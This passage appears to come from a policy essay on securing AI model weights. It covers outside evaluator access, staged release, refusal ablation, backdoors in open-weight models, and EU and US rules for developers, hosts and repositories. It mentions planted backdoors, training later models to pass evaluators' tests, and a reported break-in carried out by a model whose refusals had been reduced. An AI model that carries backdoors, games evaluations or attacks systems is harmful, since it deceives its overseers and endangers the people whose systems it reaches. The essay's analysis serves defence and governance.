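Repeating this for other blocks could recover much of the model. The evaluator usually needs only a summary, such as a classifier's score for each prompt. If each summary is one kilobyte, 100,000 of them total 100 megabytes, or 0.005% of a two-terabyte model.

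Casper and colleagues describe a design that would let evaluators write their own tests:

1. The developer gives the evaluator complete access to a mock version of the model and data.
2. The evaluator writes a test and gets it working on the mock version.
3. The developer runs the test on the real model and returns the results.

The evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the right model, though attested hardware could help verify this. The developer also sees every test and could train a later model to pass it. Casper and colleagues regard designing a secure, flexible and comprehensive interface as an unsolved problem.

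On-site work allows more flexible experiments, and other industries have long experience with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues recommend borrowing ordinary security measures: background checks, accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the task requires, and logs of every file opened and operation run. Logs deter people who expect to face consequences, but a secret can't be recovered once someone has memorised it.

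An evaluator with employee-level access could also become an insider threat. The developer can reduce this risk by giving evaluators broad read access but letting them modify only separate copies of the model. Evaluators who can't change the official weights, training data or code have no direct way to sabotage the version that customers use.

### Widening access in stages

In a *staged release*, such as the one Thinking Machines proposes, a developer gives more people access as evidence of safety accumulates. Anthropic also limits access by group. Only vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and hacking than Fable 5.1.

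Some stages could give outsiders almost as much access as open weights. In *split deployment*, the user's machine runs the model's first layers and sends the resulting activations to the developer's server, which runs the rest. The user can then modify part of the model but can't run it alone. In their 2026 paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and that constant communication between the two machines slows the model down. They also discuss models that run on encrypted inputs, but existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a leading model has.

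Staged release is difficult mainly because defenders and researchers need capable models early, but every group the developer admits may include someone who misuses or leaks the access. If each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one incident that year is about 1% with ten organisations and about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) with 1,000. Vetting lowers the risk from each organisation, but a developer can't investigate thousands as carefully as ten.

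A developer probably needs to admit only a few evaluators. If each one independently finds half of a model's serious flaws, five together find about 97%, so a sixth adds little. Real evaluators' findings overlap more than this, but a handful using different methods should still find most of what a larger group would. A few defenders would not be enough, because a hospital that fixes its own software does little for a power company's. But defenders mostly need a model that can find and repair flaws, and they can get that from its outputs without access to its internals.

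Most of these forms of access add little risk of tampering, because the altered model never leaves the developer's machines. Probabilities and summaries of activations are especially worth sharing, since they are very informative to an evaluator and of little use to a criminal. Unscreened fine-tuning and versions without refusals are riskier, because dangerous answers can leak even if the weights don't, but evaluators need them to measure worst-case capability. A few well-vetted teams should have both, under close monitoring.

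Giving outsiders a full copy of the model removes all these controls and lets them run hardly any new kinds of test. Researchers who want to experiment for years without a developer's permission can usually work on open-weight models instead. If they need to repeat an experiment on a particular closed model, the developer can keep the old version available through the interface.

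## What should governments require of those who release or alter models?

As of December 2026, most AI laws and bills apply to companies that train the largest models. They barely cover people who alter a model after its release, and a country that regulates its own developers still can't stop foreign ones from publishing weights. Governments could probably do the most good by requiring developers to test tampered versions of their models before release, and by giving some duties to the companies that host and distribute models. Banning domestic use of foreign open-weight models would do little to prevent misuse.

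### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers. Developers of open models are exempt from some paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

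The Act also applies to foreign developers who offer a model on the EU market. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines pass its duties to any company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there. The guidelines also treat whoever uploads a model to a repository such as Hugging Face as the provider, so the repository does not have these duties.

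Someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. Few attackers will come close. The number of operations needed for training is roughly

6 × (weights used for each word fragment) × (word fragments in the training data),

because each weight takes about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Suppose an attacker fine-tuned Kimi K3 (about 104 billion weights for each word fragment) on 305 million fragments, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. That would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Even for a model that only just counts as a systemic risk, a third of the original training is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, over 17,000 times as many. Refusal ablation needs no training at all.

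This rule sensibly exempts a law firm that customises a model to draft contracts, but it also exempts nearly everyone who strips out safeguards. The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative, so the Commission could in future consider what a modification does as well as how much computing it takes.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, comes fairly close to requiring tampering tests. Signatories agree to bring out a model's capabilities as fully as a realistic attacker could, using methods such as fine-tuning. They also agree to protect unpublished weights from outsiders and insiders.

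### Rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so the developer must first issue a report on the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around writing and publishing safety frameworks.

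Kimi K3 may have been trained with too little computation for these laws to apply. By the formula above, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 160 trillion word fragments to reach 10²⁶ operations, and it trained the first Kimi K2 on only about 15.5 trillion. Reinforcement learning would add more operations, but K3 could easily exceed the European threshold and still fall short of the American one.

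A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, which explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. The government has been stricter with closed models. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, which it could not have done with open-weight models.

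Three serious proposals are before Congress, and none has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, an earlier draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

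The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with weights directly:

- Publishing a model's weights, or letting customers fine-tune it, can count as a "substantial modification". A developer that opened a previously closed model would then owe a new public report.
- Large developers would need a plan to protect unpublished weights from theft and alteration. Developers would have 72 hours to report any unauthorised access to weights or change to them.
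- Information that a model provides would not count towards catastrophic risk if people can find much the same information elsewhere, but another AI model would not count as "elsewhere". This would weaken the defence that similar open models already exist.
- The regulator could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so it could not extend the law to a dangerous model that took less computing to train.

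A person who fine-tunes a model above the threshold might become a "frontier developer", because the bill counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning. But a hobbyist would at most have to report on the altered model and give notice of any serious incident, because "large" developers are those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill's sponsors have since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three proposals.

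The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval matters more for open weights than for a closed service, because a regulator can order changes to a service later. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability covered altered models, a developer could be liable for what a stranger's version did. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It does not mention open weights, for which such a power would come too late.

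The table shows whom the more settled rules reach, along with the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Rule | Developer that publishes weights | Person who alters them | Host or repository | Thief or insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full duties above 10²⁵ operations | Only after enormous modifications | Rarely | Indirectly: developers must secure the weights |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Reports above 10²⁶ operations, and more from large companies | Rarely, if ever | No | Indirectly: large developers must explain their security |
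| US voluntary framework | Testing before release, if the developer agrees | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | A new report when it opens a closed model | Rarely, if ever | No | Indirectly: security plans and reports of breaches |

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Some American officials wanted to go further after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and many American companies already used Chinese open models because they were cheap. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials had considered restricting such models in 2025. The options included putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation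 blocked these ideas, but K3's release revived them.

The best argument for restrictions is the risk of sabotage. A Chinese developer could plant a backdoor, perhaps under government pressure, and a hash check would not reveal it. One of Axios' sources described a push to publicise possible backdoors as an alternative to a ban. But restrictions would also benefit American companies that sell closed models. Another source said that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed-model laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition.

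On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter in favour of open-weight models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI. The letter argues that relying on closed models alone isn't inherently safe, because people can breach and misuse those too.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument. As Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out, the attacker was a closed OpenAI model whose refusals the company had reduced for a test. The defenders were using commercial models with restrictions on the hacking skills they needed. A capable open model might have helped them more than it would have helped the attacker. Many signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, and Microsoft rents out machines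 to run them on.

Anthropic did not sign. Critics accused it of using safety to protect its business, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not affect the people most likely to launch attacks. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

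Amodei disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. Amodei wanted to settle such questions by testing, which seems a better basis for policy than assuming an answer. But it is easier to measure a model's capability with tests than to use them to predict who will benefit from it.

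Anthropic would gain from these proposals. Large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones, and distillation directly threatens Anthropic's sales. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026), Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to collect 29 million exchanges with Claude. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from testing. Mishcon de Reya supports this structure but doesn't want AI companies to set the thresholds alone.

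That caution looked wiser in October, when Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases even harder to block. Amodei's case against a ban doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, but Congress has good reason to have someone other than Anthropic draft its testing rules.

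### Banning domestic use

Amodei's objection to a ban is convincing as far as misuse goes. A criminal who plans to hack a hospital won't stop because the model is illegal, and can download it from a foreign website. Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. A ban would work mainly on companies with lawyers and auditors.

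The objection is weaker for sabotage, because those law-abiding companies are the likely victims, and keeping a suspect model off their machines protects them from its backdoors. A government could get much of this protection by excluding untrusted models from its own systems and from critical infrastructure such as power grids. The rule should depend on who could have altered the model, since an American uploader can also tamper with a copy, and a company that fine-tunes a Chinese model for its own product hasn't necessarily removed a backdoor.

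A domestic ban on open models would not stop their release in other countries. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) warns that if the United States gave up on open models, other countries would use more Chinese ones. Hedlin wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to companies that produce open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. That might attract honest users to those models, but someone who wants a dangerous model would still choose one.

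### Testing tampered models before release

A testing rule binds the developer, who usually intends no harm but makes the irreversible decision to release the weights. For open-weight models, the rule should require tests that include malicious fine-tuning and refusal ablation, not just a test with the filters off. The EU Code already points in this direction. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent evaluators would submit their methods to the regulator when they apply for a licence, so the regulator could require tampering tests at that stage.

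Computing and revenue are easy to measure but poor guides to how dangerous a model is. A cheap first test of every large open model, with its refusals removed, would catch models like K3, which may fall below a computing threshold. Only models that came near a danger threshold would need the full test. This would also spare most small developers the cost that worries Anthropic's critics.

A national testing rule gives limited protection against weights released abroad. The EU can fine a foreign company that does business in Europe, but it can't retrieve the released weights. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. If American rules kept the most capable model closed, attackers might have to wait only about half a year for a foreign equivalent.

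Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten it too. Hedlin adds that an agreement would be easier if both countries had strong open models, because each would be giving up something similar. Governments could start with one shared test for biological weapons and set aside their other disagreements. DeepSeek's plan to require separate approval before it publishes weights suggests that at least one Chinese developer might accept such a test.

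### Duties on hosts and repositories

Companies that host or distribute models are easier to find than people who alter them. Three accounts made about half of the altered copies that 10a Labs counted, so a repository with a duty to act could have restricted much of the supply. Hosts matter most for the largest models, because few amateurs can afford to run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves.

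Governments could require repositories to confirm who uploaded a model, check any claim that it came from a trusted developer, label versions that have had their safeguards removed, and take down any version that fails a test for biological weapons capability. They could require companies that sell access to a model to tell customers about quantisation, hidden prompts and other changes. For large models without refusals, they could also require these companies to check customers' identities and watch for serious abuse.

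These duties partly work even when the developer is abroad, because they apply wherever someone distributes or runs the model. They would stop many amateurs, who depend on a ready-made copy and a machine to run it. They would be much less effective against an organised group that already has the files and rents chips. Foreign repositories could also keep offering whatever domestic ones removed.

A general ban on altered models would also hurt people with good reasons to use them. Mishcon de Reya says that commercial models regularly refuse to help with authorised security testing, even when the tester has a contract and written permission, and that running open models locally is currently the only reliable way to do some of this work. Labelling therefore makes sense for most altered models, and removal only for the few that are dangerous enough. Making hosts guarantee a model's security,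 as officials considered in 2025, would go too far. Nobody can prove that a model contains no backdoor, so cautious hosts would drop foreign models.

### Security standards for closed weights

Security standards apply to developers, but they are meant to stop thieves and insiders. The laws and the FRONTIER Act mostly let companies decide how much security they need. A government could instead set a minimum for the most capable models, using something like RAND's security levels, and send inspectors to check compliance. Such a rule would protect the weights it covers regardless of what foreign developers publish, but it would not address weights that are already public.

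Foreign releases do reduce what a thief gains. If an open model will match the stolen one at hacking within four to seven months, the theft gives an ordinary criminal only a short advantage. By the same reasoning, the EU Code lets signatories drop its security commitment for a closed model that is less capable than one people can already download.

That exemption makes sense for theft but not for sabotage. A bank that uses a closed model still needs to know that nobody has planted a backdoor in it, even if a better open model exists. Regulators could let developers of such models relax measures that only prevent copying, such as limits on outgoing data. But they should still require signed weights, records of training and two-person approval for changes for as long as anyone relies on the model.
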